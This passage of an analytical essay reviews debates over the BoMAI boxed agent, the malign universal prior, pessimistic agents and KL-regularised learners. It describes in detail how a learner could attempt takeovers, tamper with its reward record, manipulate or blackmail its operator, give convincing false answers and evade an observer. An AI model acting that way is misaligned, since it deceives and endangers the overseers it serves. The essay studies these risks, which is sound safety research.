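Since 2019, the argument has mostly been about the universal prior, which AIXI uses. It gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how much time or memory they use. It is also called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a standard statement of the case, argues that many short programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will seek influence over the prior and be able to get it.

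In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist objected that no program can calculate the universal prior. Beings inside a program therefore cannot use it or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could search for universes where someone relies on it. Someone replied that the beings need only a good approximation, and that a theory about competent agents can reasonably assume they would find one. This seems right, since anyone who made decisions with the prior would have to approximate it too, but the beings would then have to anticipate the particular approximation that person used.

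In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) described becoming less sceptical of the argument. He had believed that if the universal prior gives weight to the possibility of living in a simulation, then everyone else should too, and that this is no attack. He came to think that the prior fails to assume that the predictor is a computer inside the universe it observes. Under the prior, the observations might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a program that simulates the real universe needs extra bits to specify where they come from. A program containing agents in another universe can omit much of this information, because those agents would care only about places where somebody makes decisions.

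Wyeth also quotes a comparison by Dai in which the real universe and the agents' universe have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. A program for the real world has to specify the laws, the real universe's starting conditions and the observer's location. A program for a simulation of the real world has to specify the same laws, the agents' starting conditions and the simulation's location, so the two programs might be about equally long. If the agents run a trillion simulations, these would together outweigh the real world.

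BoMAI uses a single model, so separate simulations cannot add their weights together. This keeps agents in different universes from combining their weight, but agents within one universe still could, because BoMAI's world-models can read random bits. A single program could simulate the agents' universe and pick one of the trillion simulations at random. It would not need the 40 or so bits that specify a particular simulation, so its weight would be about as large as the combined weight of the separate programs.

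Wyeth still thought the argument needed many assumptions. The other universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late moment takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and have a lot of spare computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rivals elsewhere who have the same idea. Even then, their program loses weight over time, because every moment when they might have intervened but didn't counts against it. He guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

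One commenter under Wyeth's post preferred a simpler predictor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Its total error, measured in bits, can exceed that of any efficient program in the set by at most roughly that program's length. Another commenter replied that this bound does not rule out a program with goals, which can delay a false prediction for any length of time, or make false predictions only about options that nobody is likely to choose. That commenter offered about $400 for a post explaining why the bound would exclude such programs.

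The disagreement is still visible in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong that abramdemski last edited in February 2026. It includes a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner, who accepts in the title that the prior is malign but adds that this is "not a big deal".

### When memory costs and time does not

BoMAI's published prior penalises memory use during an episode but not computation time, which removes the starting point of Dai's argument. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system with modest memory in exponential time by adding up the contributions of the possible histories one at a time. The true world-model therefore no longer receives an exponential penalty for being slow.

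The change also deals with Christiano's objection to the prior in the first version Cohen posted, which didn't count the time spent writing out a world-model's description. A short program could use that uncounted time to calculate the outcome of every possible sequence of actions for a huge number of episodes and store the results in a table. Looking up an answer takes almost no time, so the time penalty would have had no useful effect for an inconceivably long period. The published design counts every cell of the short tape that the table fills against the program, and a complete table would be enormous because there are so many possible texts.

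But Cohen's reply about slowness no longer works, because a world-model can now simulate a whole civilisation on the unlimited tape between episodes, let it do science for any length of time, and keep only the resulting method of prediction on the short tape. The plan to deviate also needs almost no memory, because the civilisation can decide between episodes when to carry it out. If the agents eventually make false predictions about what BoMAI observes, their world-model will still stop being the most probable one, because BoMAI's most probable world-model has to become accurate in the limit. But the memory penalty doesn't cause this, and it happens only after the agents have had a chance to do harm.

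The misreporting model is harder to exclude because it never makes an error that BoMAI can observe. Suppose it computes between episodes which text would earn a good reward and have the desired effect outside, then copies that text to the short tape. A text of 100 characters drawn from 30 symbols takes about 491 cells. During the episode, the model simulates the operator's response to this text and to anything the mentor might write, and predicts 0 for everything else, so it never has to simulate the outside world.

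The misreporting model may then need less memory than the true world-model, which has to handle every text, including some strange enough to put the operator in states that are hard to represent. Suppose representing the room takes 1,000 cells after ordinary texts and 2,000 after the strangest ones. The length of the short tape is fixed for each machine, so the true model needs 2,000 cells even if no strange text ever appears. The misreporting model needs about 1,500. If that model is not benign, the Space Requirements Assumption is false.

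One could defend the assumption by calling this model benign, since its predictions depend only on a choice made before the episode and on what the operator types, not on anything BoMAI causes outside. But Theorem 5 would then offer less protection than it seems to, because BoMAI could have no interest in the outside world and still display text that the agents inside its world-model had chosen for its effects there.

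In a long conversation, the best next text depends on the operator's replies, so the misreporting model would need either a plan for each likely reply or enough memory to adapt during the episode. A model that ignores strange texts in the same way but stores no plan needs only 1,000 cells, so the memory penalty favours it over the misreporting model by a factor of β⁻⁵⁰⁰. In this example, the prior could therefore still lead BoMAI to a harmless world-model, even though the assumption behind the proof is false.

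## What the guarantee leaves open before the limit

If the Space Requirements Assumption is true and the memory penalty is severe enough, BoMAI almost certainly stops using harmful world-models eventually, but Theorem 5 sets no limit on how long this takes. The theorem would hold even if BoMAI planned with a harmful world-model in its first ten billion episodes.

Even if harmful planning is certain to end, the average wait until it does could be infinite. Suppose the chance that it continues beyond episode n were 1/n. That chance shrinks to zero, so the harmful planning would end with probability 1. But the expected number of episodes before it ended would be more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

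In the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai asked for a concrete bound on how long BoMAI would take to become benign. He added that such a bound might be of only academic interest if a single harmful episode could lead to disaster. He thought people needed either a guarantee that every episode would be benign or a limit on the total loss. Cohen could offer neither, and the published version doesn't contain either one.

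Cohen and Hutter write in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, except bounds on errors in predicting the results of the actions the agent actually takes. Nobody can bound how much reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, because the environment may contain traps. A bound on prediction errors would not have satisfied Dai, since one error could be enough for a disaster.

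### Safety by trial and error

Paul Christiano thought this kind of safety was easier to prove than Cohen made it sound, as long as nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. A comment in the thread explains why. A harmful world-model can lead BoMAI to attempt a takeover only by predicting more reward from it than the true world-model does. If BoMAI tries and the reward doesn't come, the model loses weight. This can happen only a finite number of times before BoMAI stops using that model.

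Suppose BoMAI is weighing a storage model, in which reward is whatever the memory cell holds a year later, against an operator model, in which reward is what the operator enters. If the storage model gives a tampering plan a 90% chance of success and the plan fails, its weight falls tenfold relative to the operator model's. Seven such failures would put the storage model behind even if it began with a million times as much weight, and BoMAI would not need a memory penalty for this to happen.

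However, the learner would have to attempt seven takeovers and fail at all of them, because successful tampering would appear to confirm the storage model.

Cohen replied that he had considered only designs whose safety did not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. He wanted BoMAI's predictions about unsafe plans to become correct "without ever being tested". A penalty can do this by giving the storage model too little weight for BoMAI ever to plan with it. The commenter answered that this aim went beyond what the theorem guaranteed, because many other world-models could cause similar trouble and the theorem ruled them out only after they had failed.

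The commenter seems right about the theorem, including its published version. A small enough β makes models larger than the true one unlikely to lead even in the first episode, so the remaining danger before the limit comes from smaller harmful models that are still inaccurate.

Cohen suggested reducing this danger by having the mentor lead a fixed number of episodes at the start. He thought BoMAI would then be benign when it first took over, though it might not be benign for some later period. During that period, like a self-driving car, it would be dangerous only if it were confused. He could not think of a plausible and dangerous world-model for that period, but he put little weight on this because it had taken him months to notice the storage model.

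The first part of this seems optimistic, because the mentor's episodes test predictions about texts a person would write, and BoMAI's first text may be quite different from those.

### Learning that an open door ends the reward

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer only informal claims about the time before the limit. They mainly claim that BoMAI will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. The mentor could teach it this by leading episodes in which the door opens early. If an episode of ten timesteps ends after the third, BoMAI receives seven rewards of zero. A world-model that gave each zero a 50% chance would lose weight by a factor of 128 relative to one that predicted them all with certainty.

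BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that an open door ends its reward long before it knows enough to form elaborate plans for the outside world. If it believes this, it has no reason to seek outside power, even if its other beliefs are wrong.

This is convincing for crude mistakes, such as a world-model in which rewards continue after the operator leaves. It is less convincing for the storage model, which also predicts a zero for every timestep after an early exit, unless someone changes the record later. BoMAI would have to learn that the zeros are final even when its own text leads someone to tamper with them, and no ordinary episode tests that.

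They also argue that an agent would not become unambitious by accident. They take the result to suggest that throughout BoMAI's life, "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious". Dai objected that an earlier version of this sentence would be misleading if simulated aliens could control BoMAI for a while first. Cohen agreed, but he did not think the aliens would gain control. The argument from trial and error gives another reason to doubt this claim, since an agent can attempt several takeovers and still satisfy a theorem of this kind.

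### The evidence needed to overcome a severe penalty

A severe memory penalty makes BoMAI less likely to adopt a harmful world-model, but it also delays the adoption of accurate ones. Suppose β is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, close to the value the earlier example required for a 1,000-bit program. Each extra cell then divides a world-model's prior weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. One bit of evidence doubles a model's weight relative to a rival's, so offsetting each extra cell takes 1,000 bits. If a better world-model uses a million more cells than the crude one BoMAI is using, it needs about a billion bits of evidence to overtake it.

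BoMAI gets its evidence from what an operator types. Suppose the better model's predictions gain it ten bits per reply, and an episode has ten replies. The model then gains 100 bits per episode, so it needs ten million episodes to gain a billion bits. At ten minutes per episode, running day and night, this would take about 190 years.

The estimate is optimistic for two reasons. The advantage per reply would probably shrink as BoMAI moved to better models, because they would leave less to predict. The true program may also be much longer than 1,000 bits. For a million-bit program, the earlier calculation required a β of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the same million cells would need about a trillion bits, which would take 190,000 years at the same rate.

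The mentor would be little help. BoMAI gives the larger models so little weight that the expected information from testing them is almost zero, so it rarely calls on her.

BoMAI applies the penalty once, in the prior, while evidence accumulates with every episode, so no penalty can delay the better model forever. The theorems on intelligence therefore hold for every positive β, but they do not show that BoMAI will become intelligent within a human lifetime.

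Cohen accepted that BoMAI might be useless for a long time. Dai pointed out that, under the early version's penalty on computing time, a tiny β would favour a world-model that merely copied its random bits to the output. Cohen agreed that BoMAI would use such a model for a long time, but said the model was not dangerous. He added that, with a safe β, BoMAI would be useless rather than dangerous if his reasoning about the early period was wrong.

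This is less clear for the published version, where even a world-model with very little memory can use the results of long calculations made between episodes.

### Raising the limit gradually

Dai asked whether any value of β would make BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to answer hard questions, such as how to build a safe AI without these restrictions. If there were one, the designers would have to find it without trial and error. Cohen advised them to "approach from below", starting with a very severe penalty and relaxing it. A commenter replied that the designers would still need to know how wide the safe range was, or they might overshoot it.

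Cohen then proposed keeping β at a safe value and excluding the fastest world-models instead. Once BoMAI had enough data for human-level performance to be possible, the designers would set a minimum number of computing steps per episode. They would multiply this minimum by a constant factor after each episode until BoMAI reached human level. This would let BoMAI move to slower, more accurate models without waiting for the evidence to overcome the penalty.

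Suppose the harmless world-model needed for human-level performance takes a million steps, and the harmful one takes at least two million. If the minimum starts at one step and grows by 10% per episode, it reaches a million after about 145 episodes, and the designers can stop well before two million. If the minimum tripled each episode, it could jump from just under a million to nearly three million, excluding the harmless model and leaving the harmful one. The method therefore depends on harmful models being slower by a known factor. Cohen assumed that such a factor existed, and said he still had to think more carefully about the proposal.

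The published version penalises memory, so the designers would raise a minimum number of cells, in effect exempting each world-model's first cells from the penalty. In the earlier example, the operator model needed 1,000 cells and the storage model 1,050. The exemption could safely rise to 1,000 cells, but from 1,050 onwards it would cover both models completely, and the penalty would no longer favour the operator model. If the storage model needed only 1,005 cells, the margin would be 5 cells instead of 50.

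The objection about the safe range is harder to answer in the published version, because the Space Requirements Assumption does not specify the size of the margin. The designers would also get no warning at the end of the safe range. Both models predict the same rewards for ordinary episodes, so BoMAI's performance would look the same inside and outside it.

### Whether BoMAI is safe only when it is too slow

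Christiano also asked when anyone would want to use BoMAI. Someone who had a nearly perfect model of physics and didn't care about cost could instead simulate a person and give the simulation a long time to think. He thought this would be both safer and more useful.

Cohen expected BoMAI to be far more capable than a person, because it would come close to ideal reasoning from its observations. He also thought it could be useful without a perfect model of physics. Early on, it would use rough world-models that needed much less computation. People manage with very rough models of one another, so BoMAI might surpass them long before it could simulate them exactly. He therefore thought BoMAI would be much more useful per unit of computation than a simulated person.

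Christiano answered that anyone who studies safety in the limit should also study competitiveness in the limit. If an algorithm becomes safe only because it becomes impractically slow, its behavior there is a poor guide to its behavior while people can still use it. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think BoMAI became safe by becoming slow.

Planning also takes a lot of computation. BoMAI compares every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With only two choices at each of 100 timesteps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences. Christiano doubted that the result would be smarter than a group of that many people, since they could match it by carrying out the same search by hand and would probably think of something better.

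Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the full search with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a sample of promising sequences. He expected the basic design to remain competitive, since it is an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual prior. He acknowledged that someone would have to check whether each approximation made BoMAI unsafe again. The most plausible danger was that an approximation would give goal-directed programs inside BoMAI a new way to influence its choices.

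He offered an argument, which he called "shady", that BoMAI could be safe before it had a perfect model of physics. Suppose BoMAI considered only world-models that used at most k computing steps. The best of these would replace the true model in the proofs, and BoMAI would reach its limit much sooner, though at a lower level of intelligence. This would help connect the theorem to real machines, but the proofs require the true model to be among the hypotheses, and the best approximation is still false. When all the hypotheses are false, BoMAI may never settle on the best one. The memory lemma also no longer holds, because a larger model could predict much better than the approximation.

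Cohen's informal arguments for safety apply to a BoMAI fast enough for people to use. The theorem applies only after BoMAI's world-model predicts the whole future almost perfectly, which no model that is practical to compute is likely to do.

### A pessimistic agent

The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020 has a guarantee that covers its whole lifetime. At each timestep, it selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a fraction b of the total. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it chooses the policy for which this value is highest. An agent with b = 0.95 is 95% pessimistic.

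The guarantee concerns events that have never happened in the agent's history. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If μ_E is among the models the agent considers, every plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan, or hands over to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

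Let w(μ_E) be this model's prior weight. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem can then be written as

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − b) / w(μ_E).

The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. If E is simple enough to compute for the agent's hypotheses to include μ_E, and the mentor would never cause E, then E will probably never happen. The guarantee applies from the first timestep and doesn't require a sealed room or a short horizon, so it is the kind of bound Dai wanted.

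The required pessimism may be extreme. If w(μ_E) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − b to be about 10⁻³⁰³, roughly the value of β that BoMAI needed for a program of that length. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take many actions first, so that the agent already gives the true world-model a large weight when it takes over. If the true world-model had a weight of ½ and μ_E had a millionth of that, 1 − b could be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. This is much less pessimistic, but the agent would still have to guard against possibilities it considers extremely unlikely.

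The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a simple unprecedented catastrophe will probably avoid an equally simple unprecedented success, such as the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor takes the decisive step.

The agent is still guaranteed to earn at least as much as its mentor only in the limit, where its chance of asking for help at each timestep also goes to zero. It can do better than the mentor in at least one simple case, where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter have only informal reasons to expect similar improvements on harder tasks, and they say the agent can run only with a very simple set of world-models.

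### Staying close to a trusted policy

Practical systems use a form of caution that needs less computation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners that developers had trained to stay close to a "base policy". The base policy only predicts text, such as what a person would write next. Training penalizes the learner for departing from it.

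The usual measure of this departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability of an action to the base policy's, averaged over the actions the learner takes. If the learner always chooses an action that the base policy would choose one time in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits, and if the base policy would never choose that action, it is infinite. The penalty therefore seems to exclude anything that a trusted person would never do.

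The base policy is an imitator that only predicts what the trusted person would do, so a learner can match it without matching her. Suppose she would never press a certain button, but the imitator, under uncertainty, assigns a 0.5% probability to her pressing it. A learner that matches the imitator, pressing the button 0.5% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

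Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large enough to permit nearly any behaviour. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses cover every computable policy, with more weight on shorter programs. Take any unprecedented event E and any target v below the highest reward the learner could expect. Once E has happened, there is a policy that is expected to earn more than v and whose remaining divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

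d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ).

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. U is the learner's goal, which has a very short program if it is just the sum of the rewards. The small constant d covers the code for searching through policies, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.

The proof makes a copy of each of the imitator's hypotheses that behaves identically until E happens and pursues reward from then on. The copy is longer only by the number of bits in the formula. Since E has never happened, no evidence distinguishes the copy from the original. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the trusted person starting to pursue reward after E, and the learner can exploit this.

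The pessimistic agent relies on a very similar construction, in which the hypothesis μ_E also matches the truth until E happens and then departs from it. A planner that assumes the worst responds to this possibility with caution, but a learner that only has to stay close to the imitator can treat it as permission.

The limit on divergence would have to be very strict to prevent this. Suppose the formula comes to 300 bits. A learner limited to a thousandth of a bit of divergence per word could diverge by a total of 1,000 bits over a million words. It could follow the imitator until something simple and new happened, then use 300 of those bits to switch to pursuing reward. If it were clever enough, and could get near-maximal reward only by taking control, it could then do so.

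More training data barely helps, because it doesn't change the formula and makes simple unprecedented events rarer only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to driving, where new road conditions keep appearing even after developers have collected enormous amounts of data.

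Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment, using reinforcement learning to train a language model that had to stay close to Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. Mixtral still gave simple behaviours some probability, which let the trained model adopt them while staying close to it. They called the result "not catastrophic" but "bad", and considered existing systems too weak to show the full failure. The experiment leaves open whether policies that earn nearly maximal reward are simple in practice, as the theorem requires.

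Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of giving some probability to everything she might do. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory, a learner that stays close to this imitator avoids the problem, though it has to ask for help. However, the ideal version is intractable, and they had no way to test it in practice.

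## Whether high reward means the intended task was done

Even if every guarantee holds, so that BoMAI earns at least as much reward as its mentor and has no incentive to pursue anything outside the room, all its answers could still be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues accept that high reward does not guarantee that the intended task was done. If the operator asks for the solution to a problem, BoMAI has an incentive to find a convincing solution, but a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

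### Convincing answers and correct ones

Suppose the operator gives a reward of 1 if he accepts an answer and 0 if he doesn't. The best correct answer is complicated, and he would accept it with probability 0.90. A false answer is simpler and fits what he already believes, and he would accept it with probability 0.95. BoMAI therefore gives the false answer. Over 100 questions like this, all of BoMAI's answers would be false, and the operator would accept about 95 of them.

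A truthful mentor would earn about 90, so BoMAI would meet the theorem's standard of human-level intelligence. Its world-model could also be benign, because the reward it predicts is exactly what the operator enters.

The operator could reward a false answer without being gullible. BoMAI compares every text it could display, so the risk depends on how he responds to the most persuasive false answer, not a typical one. Even if he would reject all but one in a billion false answers, BoMAI would look for the one he would accept.

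Wei Dai's example of the operator with worrying symptoms adds another reason to give a false answer. In a ten-timestep episode, the true answer, "seek help now", earns at most 1, while a false reassurance that keeps him satisfied at 0.8 per timestep earns 8. If there were only a single final reward, he could enter a 1 and leave at once. But he would enter it before a doctor had examined him, so the reward would still depend on whether he believed the answer.

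Cohen conceded in the thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that he had been "a bit sloppy" in claiming that BoMAI would do whatever task people wanted. It can do only tasks that the operator can turn into a reward without leaving the box. The operator can do this for "give an answer that sounds plausible to me", but not for "give the true answer to this difficult question".

Another commenter imagined BoMAI recommending wind farms, which then kill birds and let pests multiply. Operators could report this in a later episode, and BoMAI would improve its world-model, but the reward for the original advice would stay the same. This is a drawback of the sealed room, because the rule that makes outside events useless to BoMAI also prevents the results of its advice from affecting the reward for that advice.

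In a comment, Paul Christiano said he thought the main obstacle to BoMAI's competitiveness was that it gives answers that look good to a person rather than answers that are good. He expected someone who relied on it to quickly fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

Reward can also rise while correctness falls in real training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right, and its verdicts determined the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. On problems outside the training set, the share of correct answers peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This happened even though the horizon was short, with each reward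 depending on a single solution.

### Manipulation as the easiest route

Worse than giving a false answer, BoMAI might manipulate the operator into giving the maximum reward of 1 for anything. A commenter in the thread argued that a powerful enough BoMAI would do this whenever he would otherwise give less than 1, so it would never solve a problem harder than manipulating him.

This objection is roughly right, but BoMAI chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, not necessarily the easiest one. It gets the same reward for easy and hard work, so it has no reason to avoid effort. If manipulation works 99% of the time, BoMAI will still prefer an honest proof if it can find one that the operator will accept 99.9% of the time. The objection therefore applies most strongly to tasks where even a perfect answer leaves the operator in doubt, including the research proposals that Cohen hoped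 to get from BoMAI.

Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than other tasks. If it turned out to be easy, he thought people could change the setup and try again, because the mistake would not be catastrophic. Dai was more worried, and put the probability above 90% that some form of manipulation would be the best plan if BoMAI had enough exchanges and enough text in each. He had in mind a world view that implied the operator should be generous to BoMAI, or a series of answers that felt extremely insightful, more than hypnosis. He suggested limiting the number and length of the exchanges.

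Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well existing AI systems persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. In the last experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for conversations with professional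 fundraisers.

The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The total number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The second experiment gives some support to Dai's suggestion. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to replies of about 50 words, delivered at the speed of a human typist, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. But it still did as well as those debaters, and such a limit also leaves less room to explain a difficult truth.

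These listeners were giving opinions on policy, not checking answers to factual questions, and a trained operator might be more careful. But the AI systems were following a general prompt, while BoMAI would have thousands of episodes to learn what works on its own operators.

### Whether an easy target makes BoMAI safer

One commenter thought this weakness was the source of BoMAI's safety. On this view, a learner that can easily get full reward by manipulating the operator will not try anything more difficult, such as breaking out. Making the operator harder to manipulate therefore makes the system more useful but also more dangerous.

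Cohen disagreed. He thought BoMAI was safe because it had no goals outside the room, which depends on the seal and not on the operator's weakness. If the seal failed, he did not think a promise of high reward for a few easy steps would protect anyone.

If the room is secure, Cohen is right. Breaking out would earn BoMAI nothing, so when the operator resists manipulation, BoMAI must do the task honestly or accept a lower reward. If the room leaks, the commenter is partly right, since an operator who is easy to manipulate makes other plans less attractive. But BoMAI doesn't settle for a good enough reward. If manipulation succeeds with probability 0.9998 and an undiscovered leak would give it full reward with probability 0.9999, it will use the leak, an exception the commenter acknowledged. A weak operator is therefore unreliable protection, but anyone who improves the operator's judgment should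 still be more certain that the room is secure.

### Side effects that BoMAI does not aim at

Manipulation could also cause harm as a side effect after the episode. In Dai's example, BoMAI earns maximum reward by converting the operator to a persuasive false doctrine, and the operator then leaves the room wanting to tell everyone about it. The doctrine may spread even though BoMAI did not choose it for that purpose.

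Dai was worried about extremely persuasive bad ideas that could permanently limit what humanity achieves, rather than about an operator seizing power. A good future might require people to answer certain moral and philosophical questions correctly, and such ideas could prevent them from doing so.

Cohen agreed that nobody could rule this out. He said BoMAI might produce unprecedented states of mind, and compared this to the first nuclear reaction, when people reasonably asked whether the unprecedented temperature would ignite the atmosphere. But he thought surprising outcomes generally happen when something is optimising for them, and BoMAI would not be optimising for this one. He also looked for precedents and doubted that even Christianity had been both contagious enough and harmful enough to count.

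This argument is reassuring about harms unrelated to persuasion, such as an operator accidentally learning how to make a weapon. It is weaker for a doctrine, because a text chosen for its influence on one person will probably have some influence on others. Cohen also pointed out that the benefits he expected from BoMAI, such as new technology, would be side effects of satisfying the operator.

The evidence on how long persuasion lasts is mildly encouraging. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But those conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and an operator might spend years with BoMAI.

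The forgetting drug in the 2019 draft had a different purpose, but it would also have erased some doctrines from the operator's memory before the operator left the building. In the published version, the operator always remembers them.

### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about blackmail than about deception. Because BoMAI doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to cancel a threat once the operator had given it high rewards.

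They don't consider this extremely dangerous, for two reasons. As they noted earlier, the operator can defeat any threat by doing nothing after he leaves. Also, a threat of worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available, so BoMAI would have little reason to choose it.

The first reply works against a threat that can be carried out only if the operator knowingly helps. It is less secure if he might help without realising it, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Suppose BoMAI outputs a claim that something he has already read will lead him to cause an accident. He can't avoid acting on an idea if he doesn't know which idea it is, and he can't practically stay idle for the rest of his life. He may doubt that BoMAI can do this, but he may not be sure after months of accurate predictions about his behaviour.

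The second reply concerns only the size of the threatened harm. A smaller threat, such as a quarrel that would end the operator's marriage, might be easier to believe and would still earn the learner a high reward for bad work. The replies therefore make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't show that a high reward would mean the intended task was done.

### Sending in better-informed operators

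Cohen and colleagues answer the problem of deception mainly by arguing that people can experiment until BoMAI becomes useful, because its failures are not dangerous. Suppose operators accept a proposal and later discover a flaw in it. A team that understands the flaw enters the box to judge the next proposal. In the following episode, the team asks BoMAI for the best argument that this proposal will fail. They learn something from examining the argument, whether or not it is sound, and return better prepared.

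In the thread, Cohen imagined sending a leading cancer researcher into the box to ask for a research proposal. She would test it outside and come back knowing at least one approach that doesn't work. He thought a correct idea would probably appear eventually, since each proposal would have to convince a better-trained judge.

In the earlier example, this works if experience lowers the operator's chance of accepting the best false answer from 0.95 to below 0.90 without making him more suspicious of true ones. It seems most likely to work where tests are quick and decisive. If a treatment takes ten years to fail, the operator learns very little in a career. BoMAI also learns from each episode, and it may find new persuasive errors faster than people discover the old ones.

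Dai also pointed out that when BoMAI argues that a proposal will fail, it again chooses the text for how convincing it sounds. To find out whether the argument is sound, the team has to ask for an argument against it, then an argument against that one, and so on. Whenever they establish that an answer is bad, they have to go back and ask for another at the same point. They are searching a tree of arguments and counterarguments by hand, and the number of branches grows exponentially with its depth.

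If each point has ten plausible replies and arguments run six steps deep, there are a million lines of argument. Exploring them all in ten-minute episodes, run day and night, would take about 19 years.

Cohen agreed that the search was exponential. He expected the operator to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, until BoMAI learned that correct reasoning was a good way to seem convincing. Dai answered that people might instead have a great many blind spots, which BoMAI would exploit one after another over successive episodes. He didn't think anyone could tell which would happen without a superintelligent system to test.

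### Adding an observer

To guard against manipulation, Cohen suggested dividing the room in half. The operator would talk to BoMAI while a second person watched him for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate. The observer could only end the episode. In another version, he could set all of its rewards to zero.

Suppose the observer cancels the reward in 10% of manipulative episodes and, by mistake, in 2% of honest ones. In the earlier example, the expected reward would then be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 for the false answer and 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 for the correct one, so even a fairly unreliable observer would make honesty the better plan.

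But these rates would change, because BoMAI would look for false answers that the observer does not notice. An operator persuaded by a bad argument may look exactly like one persuaded by a good argument, so the observer is useful mainly against manipulation that makes people behave strangely.

If one arrangement failed, Cohen wanted to adjust it and try again. Dai thought this increased the danger. Suppose 2% of the many ways to manipulate an operator would have catastrophic side effects. People who run BoMAI once and abandon the design after a failure take a 2% risk. If they instead block each method they discover and try again, the total risk reaches about 33% after 20 failures. Cohen was not convinced, because he considered catastrophic side effects very unlikely. Dai's reasoning seems correct, but its importance depends on that percentage, which nobody knows.

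### Two opposed debaters in the room

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, partly to avoid searching the tree by hand. Each debater looks for the strongest reply at every step, so the judge only has to follow one line of argument. In the six-step example, he would read six texts instead of exploring a million lines.

Cohen suggested putting two copies of BoMAI in the room and giving one of them 1 minus the other's reward. Dai objected that each would have to simulate the other exactly, which is impossible. Cohen withdrew the idea and offered an unfinished alternative based on minimax, the standard method for games such as chess. Each learner would model a world that responds to a pair of actions and would choose its action assuming that its opponent makes the most damaging choice. Nobody has extended BoMAI's theorems to this arrangement.

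Dai also asked what the judge should do if debater A claims that debater B is manipulating him and that he must stop reading B's texts. The judge can't hear B's defence if he stops, but he may lose his judgment if he continues. Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading and give A a 25% chance of winning. This discourages false accusations by a debater who already has a better than 25% chance, but Dai pointed out that it rewards real manipulation. A debater with a 50% chance of winning honestly could raise it to 75% by manipulating the judge, even if its opponent exposed it every time.

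Cohen then proposed that A should have to answer B's texts with arguments, without asking the judge to stop reading. This assumes that mystifying a judge is harder than exposing an attempt to do so, an assumption he attributed to the original debate proposal. Dai compared a human mind to software with an undiscovered security flaw. If a certain text could take control of the judge immediately, no counterargument would arrive in time. Dai found no argument for the assumption in the debate paper, and Cohen had little to add.

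### How debate affects human and AI judges

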